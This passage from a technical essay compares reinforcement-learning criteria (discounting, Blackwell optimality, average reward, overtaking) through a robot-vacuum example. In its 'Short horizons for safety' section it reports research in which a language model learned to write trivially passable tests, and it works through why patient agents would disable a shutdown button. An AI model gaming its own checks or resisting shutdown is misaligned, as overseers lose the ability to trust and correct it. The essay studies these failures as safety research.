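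| γ | Delay after which a loss of 10,000 weighs less than 1 | At ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 917 steps | 92 seconds |
| 0.999 | 9,206 steps | 15 minutes |
| 0.9999 | 92,099 steps | 2.6 hours |

Damp takes days to ruin a floorboard, so for a real robot acting ten times a second, all three settings are too low.

The outcome is worse if the robot can flood the floor at every step. Each flooding is worth 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 points to the robot, so it values always flooding about 57 points more than never flooding. The owner gets 1,000 extra points over the first 1,000 steps, then loses 9,999 points on every step after that. The robot doesn't reconsider when the boards start to fail, because geometric discounting is dynamically consistent. It can't undo the earlier damage, and the next flooding is still worth 0.57 points to it.

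Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run a policy forever when it is suboptimal only because someone misspecified the criterion. For a mopping robot, the question is mainly about money, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the 10,000 points represent.

### Training on one sum and reporting another

Judging by how they test their agents, many researchers seem not to want this impatience. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that most researchers train with γ below 1 but report the plain sum of rewards over a run. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers could measure the discounted sum by ending each test run at random, with a chance of 1−γ at every step. In practice, they use test runs of a fixed length.

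So researchers often tune γ by trying several settings and keeping the one with the best undiscounted score. This is sensible as long as the tests last long enough to show what the agent neglects. The flooding robot would pass a 1,000-step test with 1,000 extra points, because the test would end just before the first floorboard fails.

Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of the discount factor in *actor-critic* algorithms, which train a policy, called the *actor*, alongside a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. When an action leads to a better result than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it again.

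To maximize the discounted sum of rewards from the start of a run, an actor-critic algorithm must discount future rewards in the critic and also multiply each adjustment to the actor by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start, because later steps count for less in that sum. Practitioners usually keep γ in the critic but leave γᵗ out of the actor, because it would make later adjustments too small. At γ = 0.99, an adjustment made at step 500 would shrink to 0.7% of its size, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the second half of a 1,000-step run.

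An agent trained in this mismatched way cares as much about acting well at step 500 as at step 0, but at each step it still looks only about 100 steps ahead. The ruined floorboard still counts as 0.43 points, so the mismatch doesn't stop the agent from ruining the floor. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Nota and Thomas that the mismatched adjustments don't follow the gradient of any fixed objective, so a designer who uses this method can't say exactly which sum the agent is maximising.

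To find out why the mismatch helps, Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots to run, hop and stand up. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular actor-critic algorithm, on six tasks of at most 1,000 steps. They gave the critic a discount factor of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, and ran each setting 30 times. The best factor was below 1 on every task, even though they scored the robots by undiscounted reward.

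Noise explains part of this, but discount factors below 1 still did better when the critic's training was made less noisy. Giving the critic extra samples of what could happen next should help, or at least do no harm. That was roughly the result with the critic's discount factor at 0.99, but at 1 the extra samples significantly reduced performance on four of the six tasks.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed discounting from the critic and trained it to predict the undiscounted sum of rewards over the next H steps, with H from 16 to 1,024. When the neural network had to learn only the predictions up to H, an intermediate H usually worked best. When it had to learn all 1,024 predictions, regardless of which one the actor used, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. They conclude that predictions over different horizons need different internal features, and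 that the features for long horizons may be harder to learn. This explanation of why γ = 0.99 is so popular is persuasive, and it depends entirely on how neural networks learn.

They also tested the case where the designer does want the discounted sum, using two simulated robots with six discount factors each. The usual method, which leaves out γᵗ, got better discounted scores than the mathematically correct one in 8 of the 12 combinations, apparently because late steps resemble early ones, so learning from them helps. Then they reversed the sign of the reward after γᵗ had fallen below 5%, which at γ = 0.99 happens at step 299. The usual method then did far worse than the correct one in 10 of the 12 combinations, because it was learning from steps that hardly counted towards the discounted sum.

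OpenAI deliberately lengthened the horizon of OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2, by raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. According to the company's 2018 announcement, this increased the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. Matches last about 45 minutes, so even with the higher γ, the agents gave the result only about 0.2% of its full weight at the start of a match.

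### When more patience makes things worse

A high γ doesn't always match what people want better than a low one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents rewarded by a person who watches them and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. They noticed that all earlier projects of this kind had discounted unusually heavily, though nobody had remarked on it. Even the project with γ = 0.99 did so, because its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, which gave a reward one second away a weight of just 0.13.

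Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents in earlier experiments, either to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more positive reward than negative. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game did so.

This generosity causes trouble when a task ends at a goal, because the praise ends there too. Suppose a trainer gives an average of 0.5 points per step as the agent moves about, and 10 points for reaching the goal. Circling forever is worth 0.5/(1−γ), which is 5 points at γ = 0.9 and 50 points at γ = 0.99. The agent heads for the goal in the first case and keeps circling in the second. At γ = 1, circling has infinite value, and no finite bonus for reaching the goal can exceed that. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

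In their first experiment, Knox and Stone took records of 19 people who had each trained the hill-climbing car, and built a model of each person's rewards. New agents then learned from these models under various discount factors (γ), for 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each. At γ = 1, the agents ended up with the worst possible score for all 19 models, failing to reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. The agents that failed collected more of the predicted human reward than those that reached the top, and the five failing agents that Knox and Stone watched were driving in loops.

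However, the original trainers had taught agents with γ = 0 and might have rewarded a patient agent differently. A second experiment tested this with 42 people recruited online, who each taught an agent to cross a small grid to a goal 19 moves away. The agents had a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and success became steadily rarer as γ rose. The number of agents that reached the goal all five times differed significantly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but not between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44).

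Some trainers adapted. One, teaching an agent with γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of rewards contained a loop that an agent with γ = 1 would have followed forever.

The most likely explanation is that a trainer's key press means something different from a reward for a gram of dust. A trainer who presses "good" after a step to the left usually means that left was the right way to go, which already takes the goal into account. Adding up many such judgements counts the same progress repeatedly. If so, a low γ fits what the trainer meant better, and a high γ makes the agent more patient than anyone intended. Both experiments used tasks that end at a goal, and Knox and Stone say that it would take more analysis to establish γ = 0 as the ideal for human-given reward in general.

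### Paying language models to be brief

Some designers explicitly train language models to be impatient. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers. For mathematics problems, developers often give a reward of 1 if an automatic checker finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the chance of a correct answer, so a correct solution that takes 4,000 tokens earns the same reward as one that takes 400. But the longer solution takes more time and computing power to produce.

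Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, started from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, in its undiscounted form. They then changed the reward for each answer to

$$R = \gamma^{K} \cdot r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the checker's 1 or 0, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is a separate reward for laying out the answer properly.

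At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.82 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.67 after 400. Suppose a model can solve a set of problems in 400 tokens every time, or in 200 tokens 85% of the time. The shorter method is worth 0.85 × 0.82, or about 0.70, so training favours it even though it is less accurate. At γ = 0.9999, the shorter method is worth 0.83 and the longer one 0.96, so training favours the more accurate method.

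Ayoub and colleagues prove that this holds in general when γ is close enough to 1. If p is the chance of success and L the average length of a successful attempt, the discounted value is approximately

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

As γ approaches 1, the part that involves length shrinks towards zero, so a difference in p outweighs any difference in L, and length decides only between equally accurate policies. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problems and the model, so Ayoub and colleagues searched for the value by lowering γ until accuracy in training began to fall.

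Here are some of their results.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1% | 91.1% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH (competition problems) | 64.8% | 64.6% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 14.0% | 19.3% | −37% |
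| Phi-4 | Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | −33% |

Across all twelve combinations of model and test, answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three combinations, by at most 1.2 percentage points, and rose in the others. The large gain on AIME amounts to between one and two more correct answers, because that test has only 30 problems.

Accuracy held steady partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose which runs to report. For each model and dataset, they considered only the values of γ for which the discounted model matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one that gave the shortest answers. They also gave the discounted models more attempts when necessary, so that both versions learned from a similar amount of text. The results therefore show that a carefully chosen γ can shorten answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that discounting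 is harmless by default. When Ayoub and colleagues varied γ more freely for another model, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could make it less accurate.

Even when a designer uses discounting to get shorter responses, the agent may cut things the designer wanted to keep. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the entire response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags the checker needed, or shortened its answer by dropping zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that if a model changes too quickly under discounting, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They added a penalty on large changes to prevent this.

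A designer could write the same preference into the reward function as a small penalty per token. Ayoub and colleagues treat the two approaches as equivalent in this setting, but they seem to differ for wrong answers. Under their formula, a wrong answer earns no correctness reward at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early on a problem it can't solve, whereas a flat penalty would reward it for doing so. An advantage of the penalty is that anyone who reads the reward function can see it.

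### Short horizons for safety

Other researchers want short horizons because they worry about what a patient agent might learn to do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on multi-step *reward hacking*. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. In the multi-step kind, an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software, which has to pass those tests. It earns reward for correct tests, but nobody checks that they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward went up while the quality of its software, judged by a separate set of good tests, stayed low.

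MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on the reward that immediately follows it, which is the same as setting γ = 0. The model then gains nothing from writing easy tests, because the reward for passing them belongs to a later step. So that the model can still learn to do long tasks, an overseer adds an approval score for how much each action seems likely to help later. In the software experiment, the model trained this way had a lower measured reward than the one trained ordinarily but wrote much better software.

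The overseer has to judge an action by its expected consequences, before seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on actual outcomes, multi-step hacking could return even though the agent was still short-sighted.

If we trained the mopping robot this way, it would give no weight itself to the ruined floorboard. An overseer who knows what damp does to wood could take 2 points off for each flooding, which outweighs the 1-point gain without reproducing the full 10,000 points. But if the overseer knows nothing about damp, the robot will flood the floor and won't learn from the later loss. An ordinary agent with a high enough γ could learn about the damage from experience.

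Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They recall a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent wouldn't learn such moves unless its overseer could see their merit. The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user. For these reasons, and because they thought the systems of the time posed limited risks, they advised against training those systems with MONA. They meant it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

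Another safety argument for impatience is that more patient agents are harder to keep from interfering with their own shutdown buttons, as Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and expects someone to switch it off at step 50. Preventing this is worth γ⁵⁰/(1−γ) to the agent, which is about 0.05 points at γ = 0.9, 61 at 0.99 and 951 at 0.999. If an agent loses 1 point by disabling the button, only the one with γ = 0.9 leaves it alone.

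But that agent also gives little weight to anything that happens much later. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 10,000 points that arrives after 100 steps counts as a loss of only 0.27, so the agent will cause it for an immediate gain of 1. The agent ranks futures the same way whether the designer picked 0.9 to protect the shutdown button or picked it to speed up training and didn't notice the short horizon.

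Choosing the horizon deliberately therefore answers only part of the complaint. The impatience is now intended, and the designer knows which harms the agent will neglect, but someone still has to deal with those harms. Ayoub and colleagues checked that accuracy held up, and MONA relies on an overseer to judge long-term consequences. A designer who sets γ = 0.9 to protect the shutdown button and adds nothing else has no safeguard against damage to the floorboards.

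## What does average reward ignore, and is it the limit of patient discounting?

A designer who scores the robot vacuum by its average reward has no discount factor to set and no horizon beyond which damage stops counting. If flooding the floor loses the vacuum 10,000 points on every step from next year onward, it lowers the average by 10,000, however many steps away next year is. But if the losses eventually stop, they don't lower the average at all.

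### The gain of a policy

The gain of a policy is its expected long-run mean reward per step, and it can depend on where the robot starts. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step upstairs and 0.4 in the basement, and can't climb stairs. If it cleans whichever floor it is on, its gain is 1 if it starts upstairs and 0.4 if it starts in the basement. If it starts on the top stair with an even chance of falling to the basement, its gain is 0.7, although each run averages either 1 or 0.4 in the long run.

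Most results about the gain concern a *finite Markov decision process*, or finite MDP, which is a task with finitely many states and actions, Markov rewards, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A robot that follows a stationary policy in such a process eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Dewanto and Gallagher call the process *unichain* if every stationary policy has only one such group. A policy's gain is then the same from every starting state, because the steps before the robot reaches the group don't affect the long-run mean. The house with the basement is *multichain*, since a robot can end up permanently on either floor.

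The best achievable gain can be the same from every starting state even in some multichain processes. This happens whenever the robot can get from any state to any other by taking suitable actions. It can then travel to the most rewarding part of the house, and the trip doesn't change the long-run average.

### A million points for nothing

Suppose one policy earns 1 point per step, and another earns the same but also loses a million points on the first step. The second policy's mean reward is 0 after a million steps, 0.999 after a billion, and 1 in the limit, so average reward ranks the two policies equally. In general, if two reward streams differ only over a finite stretch, by a total of D points, their means after T steps differ by D/T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

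This violates monotonicity, which requires the policy without the loss to be strictly better. Jonsson calls average reward the most studied criterion for undiscounted problems and the easiest to criticise. In his example, an agent's first action earns either 2 points or c points, and either way the agent then earns 2 points on every second step. Both choices average 1 point per step, so taking the 2 points is optimal under average reward even if c is a billion.

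Even infinitely many improvements can leave average reward unchanged if they become rare enough. A robot that collects an extra gram at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on collects infinitely many extra grams, but only seven in the first million steps. The extra grams per step shrink toward zero, so its long-run average doesn't change.

Tasks that end are an extreme case. Designers often model the end of a task as a final state that the agent never leaves and that always gives a reward of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that every policy that ends the task then has a gain of 0, so a robot that cleans the whole house before it stops ties with one that stops without cleaning anything. The designer can avoid this by sending the robot back to the start after each run, but the gain is then reward per step rather than per run, so collecting 50 grams in 100 steps beats collecting 90 grams in 300.

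Average reward ignores finite losses, so it favours any permanent improvement in reward per step, however large the finite loss needed to get it. Suppose the robot can give up a million points now to earn an extra 0.001 points per step forever. At ten steps per second, it recovers the loss in about three years. If the improvement is only 0.000001 points per step, it needs about 3,200 years. Average reward favours both trades, though the owner of a robot that will last five years should refuse the second.

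An agent like this may also put off acting forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives no reward until it takes a certain action, which gives a one-time reward of (k − 1)/k if first taken at step k. If the agent has m steps, it does best to wait until the last one. As m grows, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never acts and receives no reward.

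### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*, and it has the highest possible gain. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof in two steps.

For a fixed policy, each state's discounted value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and the solution for each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ.

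A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that pick one action in each state. So there is some γ below 1 above which no two different value curves cross. Above that γ, the order of the policies never changes, and a policy that is best from every state remains best as γ approaches 1.

To see why this policy also has the highest gain, we can use an expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Blackwell:

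$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{g(s)}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + e_\gamma(s)$$

Here g(s) is the policy's gain from state s, h(s) is a constant that reflects early rewards and losses, and the last term vanishes as γ approaches 1. If one policy has a higher gain than another, the difference in the first term outweighs the differences in the other terms once γ is close enough to 1.

If two policies have equal gains, discounting ranks them by h(s), which average reward ignores. The million-point loss on the first step separates the two policies by a million points at every γ. When we multiply the discounted values by 1 − γ to turn them into averages, the gap becomes 1,000 at γ = 0.999, 1 at γ = 0.999999, and 0 in the limit. Average reward is therefore the limit of rescaled discounted scores, but it doesn't preserve their ranking. A discounting robot avoids the loss however patient it is, but a robot that maximises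 average reward has no reason to.

### Why a high γ isn't enough

Patient discounting finds policies with the highest average reward and also avoids pointless losses, but only if γ is above a threshold. The theorem guarantees that each process has such a threshold, which can be anywhere below 1. Using γ = 0.999 for every process, a suggestion Naik raises in his lecture, can therefore fail.

In the first section, mapping for 100 steps to raise the reward from 1 to 1.2 per step gave a higher discounted return than not mapping only when γ was above about 0.9982. If the mapping takes d steps, it gives the higher average reward for every d, but the threshold for γ becomes $1.2^{-1/d}$. If it raises the reward only to 1.01, the threshold is $1.01^{-1/d}$.

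| Steps without reward (d) | Threshold for a 20% improvement | Threshold for a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9982 | 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 0.99998 | 0.999999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999998 | 0.99999999 |

At ten steps per second, 10,000 steps take only 17 minutes. Whatever γ below 1 the designer picks, a reward delayed long enough counts for almost nothing. Hutter makes the same point by noting that an effective horizon of 5 moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

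Trying several values of γ doesn't reveal the threshold either. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any finite list of discount factors, there is a process with two policies whose ranking reverses at exactly those values. A designer who gets the same policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 can't rule out a reversal at 0.9999.

They also correct a common misreading of Blackwell's theorem, which they find in Dewanto and Gallagher's paper among others. In their example, an agent has three options: take 1 point at once, get 6 points after one step and lose 8 after two, or get 8/3 after one step and lose 16/9 after two. The first option is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upward. But at γ = 0.75, the third is also worth exactly 1, so a program that computes an optimal policy may return it, even though it is worse at every higher γ. The threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal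 is therefore 0.75. Grand-Clément and Petrik call it the *Blackwell discount factor*.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

Grand-Clément and Petrik were the first to bound this threshold for every finite MDP whose probabilities and rewards are fractions. If the process has n states, m is a common denominator for all the fractions, and r is the largest numerator of any reward in size, then the threshold is below 1 − η, where

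$$\eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2n-1, \qquad L = 2n\, r\, m^{2n}\, 4^n$$

The proof starts from the γ at which two policies have equal value. This γ is a root of a polynomial of degree at most N, and multiplying through by the denominators turns the coefficients into whole numbers whose absolute values sum to at most L. The number 1 is also a root. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the threshold must be at least some minimum distance from 1.

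For ten states, with probabilities that are multiples of 0.1 and rewards that are multiples of 0.1 between −1 and 1, the formula gives that distance as about 10⁻⁵⁵³, which is too small for a computer's standard number format to store.

Later proofs guarantee a much larger distance. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) gives a bound of about 10⁻³⁰ for the same ten states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) raises this to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to smaller polynomials.

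Allamigeon and colleagues also construct a process whose threshold is extremely close to 1, so no proof can raise the guaranteed distance for ten states by more than another factor of about 1,000. In a ten-state version, the agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or lose 19 points to attempt a climb. The climb has nine stages, each with a 1-in-10 chance of success, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. At the top, it earns 1 point per step forever. Each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so the expected loss before reaching the top is 19 billion points. Climbing is still the better choice under average reward. Under discounting, it is better only if the agent's effective horizon is longer than about 19 billion steps, or 60 years at ten steps per second.

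If every action has only one possible outcome, γ doesn't have to be nearly as close to 1 to guarantee a policy with the highest average reward as it does when outcomes are random. For such a problem with ten states and whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, any γ above about 0.99985 is enough, according to Allamigeon and colleagues' formula.

A high γ also takes more computing time. According to Gaubert and colleagues, the work needed to find a discounted-optimal policy grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon when the rules of the process are known, and with the cube of the horizon for some methods that learn from samples. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 would then multiply the work by about 100 in the first case and a million in the second. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a γ very close to 1 causes rounding problems. At γ = 1 − 10⁻¹³, a policy that averages 1 point per step has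 values near 10 trillion, and standard computer arithmetic loses differences smaller than about 0.002.

A designer who can accept a slightly lower average needs much less patience. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot can get from any state to any other in at most H steps on average. Then no starting state can be worth over H points more than another, since the robot could always walk to the better one. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result that a γ of 1 − ε/H is then enough to come within ε of the best average. If H is 1,000 and the designer can tolerate a loss of 0.01 points per step, γ = 0.99999 is enough. This is the most useful form of the advice to set γ high, but the designer has to know H.

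### An agent that grows more patient with age

Blackwell's limit compares more and more patient agents at the same moment. Hutter instead follows one agent as it gets older. He allows any weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ … with a finite sum, fixed to dates, and any bounded reward stream, whether or not the rewards are Markov. At step k, the discounted value is the weighted mean of the rewards still to come:

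$$V_k = \frac{w_k r_k + w_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \cdots}{w_k + w_{k+1} + \cdots}$$

Hutter proves that if V_k converges as k grows, and the average reward over the first m steps converges as m grows, the two limits are equal.

The case of a constant γ has a short proof. Here $V_k = (1-\gamma)r_k + \gamma V_{k+1}$. If we solve this for $r_k$ and average over the first m steps, most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} r_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} V_k + \frac{\gamma\,(V_1 - V_{m+1})}{m(1-\gamma)}$$

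The last term vanishes as m grows. The average reward is therefore the long-run average of the discounted values, and if those values approach a limit, the average reward approaches it too.

The reverse can fail, as the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … shows. Its average is 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted value alternates forever between about 0.526 and 0.474. Hutter shows that which limit guarantees the other depends on how the effective horizon grows. For general weights, we can measure the horizon at step k by dividing the total weight from step k onward by the weight on step k, which gives 1/(1−γ) in the geometric case.

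| Weight on step k | Effective horizon at step k | Which limit guarantees the other |
|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1−γ), constant | Discounted guarantees average |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | Each guarantees the other |
| 1/(k ln²k) | about k ln k | Average guarantees discounted |

The first section's stream of 1s and 0s in blocks that keep doubling in length illustrates the last row. Its average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but under these weights the horizon eventually covers so many blocks that the discounted value approaches 1/2.

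The two rules can make different choices even though they agree in the limit. At γ = 0.9, the robot sucks up the gravel and burns out its motor. Its discounted value and average reward are then both 0, as the theorem requires.

The weights in the middle row make an agent more farsighted as it ages, without making it break its plans. Suppose the robot can do its 100 steps of mapping at any time. At γ = 0.99 it never makes the map. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), its best plan is to clean until about step 1,050 and then make the map, and it keeps to this plan. Hutter likes that nobody has to choose a timescale in advance. But the young robot is very short-sighted. Half of the total weight is on the first step, so 15 points from gravel are worth 7.5 to it then, while cleaning forever is worth 1. The owner would have to keep the gravel away from it for the first 14 steps.

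### When the discount factor cancels out

Naik argues that for many endless tasks, the discounted objective isn't well defined. If the robot has few enough states to store a separate action for each, there is always a policy that is best from every state. A robot with a camera has far too many states for that, so designers use *function approximation*, typically a neural network, which has to treat many states alike. The network may then be unable to represent the best policy. Of the policies it can represent, one may have higher discounted values in the kitchen and another in the bedroom, and the objective of maximising the value of every state doesn't determine which is better.

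The designer needs a single score, and an obvious choice is a weighted average of the states' values. Naik considers weighting each state by how often the robot starts there, or by how often the policy visits it. For the second option, let μ(s) be the long-run share of steps that the policy spends in state s, and J the weighted average:

$$J = \sum_s \mu(s)\,V_\gamma(s)$$

Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Averaged with the weights μ, the immediate rewards give the gain g. The next-state values give J again, because one more step leaves the long-run shares unchanged. So J = g + γJ, and therefore

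$$J = \frac{g}{1-\gamma}$$

For example, a robot that alternates between earning 2 points and nothing has a discounted value, at γ = 0.9, of about 10.53 when the next reward is 2 and about 9.47 when it is 0. The mean of the two values is 10, which equals the robot's average reward (1) divided by 1 − γ (0.1).

This score ranks policies exactly as average reward does, whatever the value of γ. Naik, Richard Sutton and three colleagues stated the conclusion in the title of a 2019 workshop paper, *Discounted RL is not an Optimization Problem*. On this view, γ is a setting of the learning algorithm and not part of the task definition.

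The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the choice of weights. If we score policies from the robot's starting state, the front door, γ matters as much as ever. At γ = 0.9, eating the gravel scores 15 and steady cleaning scores 10. If we weight states by each policy's own visits, the gravel policy scores 0, because in the long run it spends all its time with a dead motor. Early losses disappear because this weighting grades each policy only on where it ends up. That suits a designer who cares about the robot's long-run performance, but an owner who has just switched the robot on has good reason to score it from the front door.

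### Learning without a discount factor

Designers who do want average reward can learn it with small changes to familiar algorithms. Naik describes differential Q-learning, which he, Yi Wan and Sutton published in 2021. It keeps ordinary Q-learning's estimates, written Q(s, a), but drops γ and adds a running estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward. After each step, it computes the error

$$\delta = r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

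where s′ is the next state, and moves both Q(s, a) and $\bar r$ a little in the direction of δ. The estimates measure how much more than the average the robot can expect to collect after each action. These totals stay finite, under suitable conditions on the process, because the surpluses and deficits cancel out in the long run.

A robot that is still learning tries poor actions on purpose, and the mean of its rewards so far would include the rewards from those actions. Using δ to update $\bar r$ corrects for this, so $\bar r$ can approach the average reward of the policy the robot is trying to learn.

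Naik stresses that the program hardly differs from ordinary Q-learning, though the mathematics behind it is very different. Without γ, the repeated sweeps that compute values are no longer a contraction, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that the basic version may never converge. When the designer knows all the rules of the process, Grand-Clément and Petrik note that linear programming, a standard technique, can find a policy with the highest average reward directly, without sweeps or guessing γ.

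### Rare accidents and slow changes

Many learning algorithms for average reward assume that the process is unichain or something similar. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this assumption can be restrictive in practice. They add that checking whether a process is unichain is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Hutter gives the simpler objection that a realistic task doesn't always let an agent get back to where it was, since some events, such as losing an arm, are irreversible.

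When events are irreversible, a tiny change in a policy can change its gain drastically. Suppose the upstairs robot has a one-in-a-trillion chance per step of falling into the basement for good. At ten steps per second, it will take about 3,200 years to fall, on average. Its gain is still 0.4, because it eventually falls and stays there forever. If the chance were exactly zero, its gain would be 1. A timid policy that earns 0.5 per step and never goes near the stairs therefore has a higher gain than the risky one, and an owner who chose it for that reason would lose half the dust for the life of the machine. At γ = 0.999, the same risk lowers a discounted value of 1,000 by less than a millionth of a point. The jump in gain is also a problem for methods that improve a policy by small adjustments, since they rely on small changes having small effects.

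Even when nothing is irreversible, a process can be slow to *mix*, meaning that the robot's starting point still affects where it is likely to be many steps later. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step in one wing of the house and nothing in the other, and has a 1-in-10,000 chance per step of switching wings. Its gain is 0.5 whichever wing it starts in. But about 90% of 1,000-step trials contain no switch, so their average reward is exactly 0 or 1. To tell whether a new policy raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.51, a designer needs trials long enough to include thousands of switches, and each switch takes 10,000 steps on average.

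## What do overtaking criteria settle that average reward cannot?

If two robots earn the same rewards except that one loses a million points on its first step, they have the same long-run average reward, but the running total of the robot with the loss stays a million points behind. Overtaking criteria rank reward streams by comparing running totals, so they count early losses without discounting later ones.

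### From Ramsey to Gale

In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey asked how much of its output a nation should save. In his model, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, labour works with a single good that never wears out, and nothing is uncertain. Ramsey refused to discount the wellbeing of later generations. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) notes that he called the practice "ethically indefensible". But without discounting, the total wellbeing of an endless line of generations is usually infinite.

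Ramsey assumed that wellbeing has a highest level, which he called bliss, and added up how far each year falls short of it. Suppose bliss is 10 points a year. If a nation gets 9 points, then 9.5, then 9.75, and keeps halving the gap, its total shortfall is 2. If it instead saves hard, getting 6 points in the first year and reaching bliss in the second, its shortfall is 4, so the first plan is better. If it stays at 9 forever, its shortfall is infinite. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explains that Ramsey's method ranks only the plans that approach bliss quickly enough, and treats the rest as clearly inferior.

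In 1965, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed comparing the running totals of two plans directly, a method that doesn't require a state of bliss. In the example, the first nation's total eventually stays about 2 points ahead of the second's, which equals the difference between their shortfalls. The new method therefore agrees with Ramsey's where his works, and it can also rank plans that grow without limit.

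The stricter of the two versions of overtaking in the first section is von Weizsäcker's. The other, David Gale's from 1967, ignores gaps that shrink to zero. Economists often call Gale's version the *catching-up* criterion, but Jonsson calls it overtaking.

### Brock's axioms

Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, derived the overtaking criterion from axioms. His main condition is roughly that one endless stream is better than another if, for every large enough n, it is better when we cut both off after n steps.

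We then need a ranking of streams that stop. Three conditions are enough to ensure that we rank them by their plain sums: monotonicity, anonymity and *additivity*, which means that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. Anonymity implies that 5 points now and nothing later is as good as nothing now and 5 points at the next step. Additivity lets us subtract the second stream from both, so gaining 5 points now and losing 5 at the next step is as good as getting nothing. Moving points between steps therefore makes no difference, and we can move all of a finite stream's points to its first step. The stream with more points there is better by monotonicity.

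Brock's condition extends this ranking to endless streams. One stream is better than another if its running total is eventually always higher. Average reward does not extend the ranking of finite streams, because it ties any two streams that stop, since both average zero in the long run. It does rank 2 points per step forever above 1 point per step forever.

### What is a one-step delay worth?

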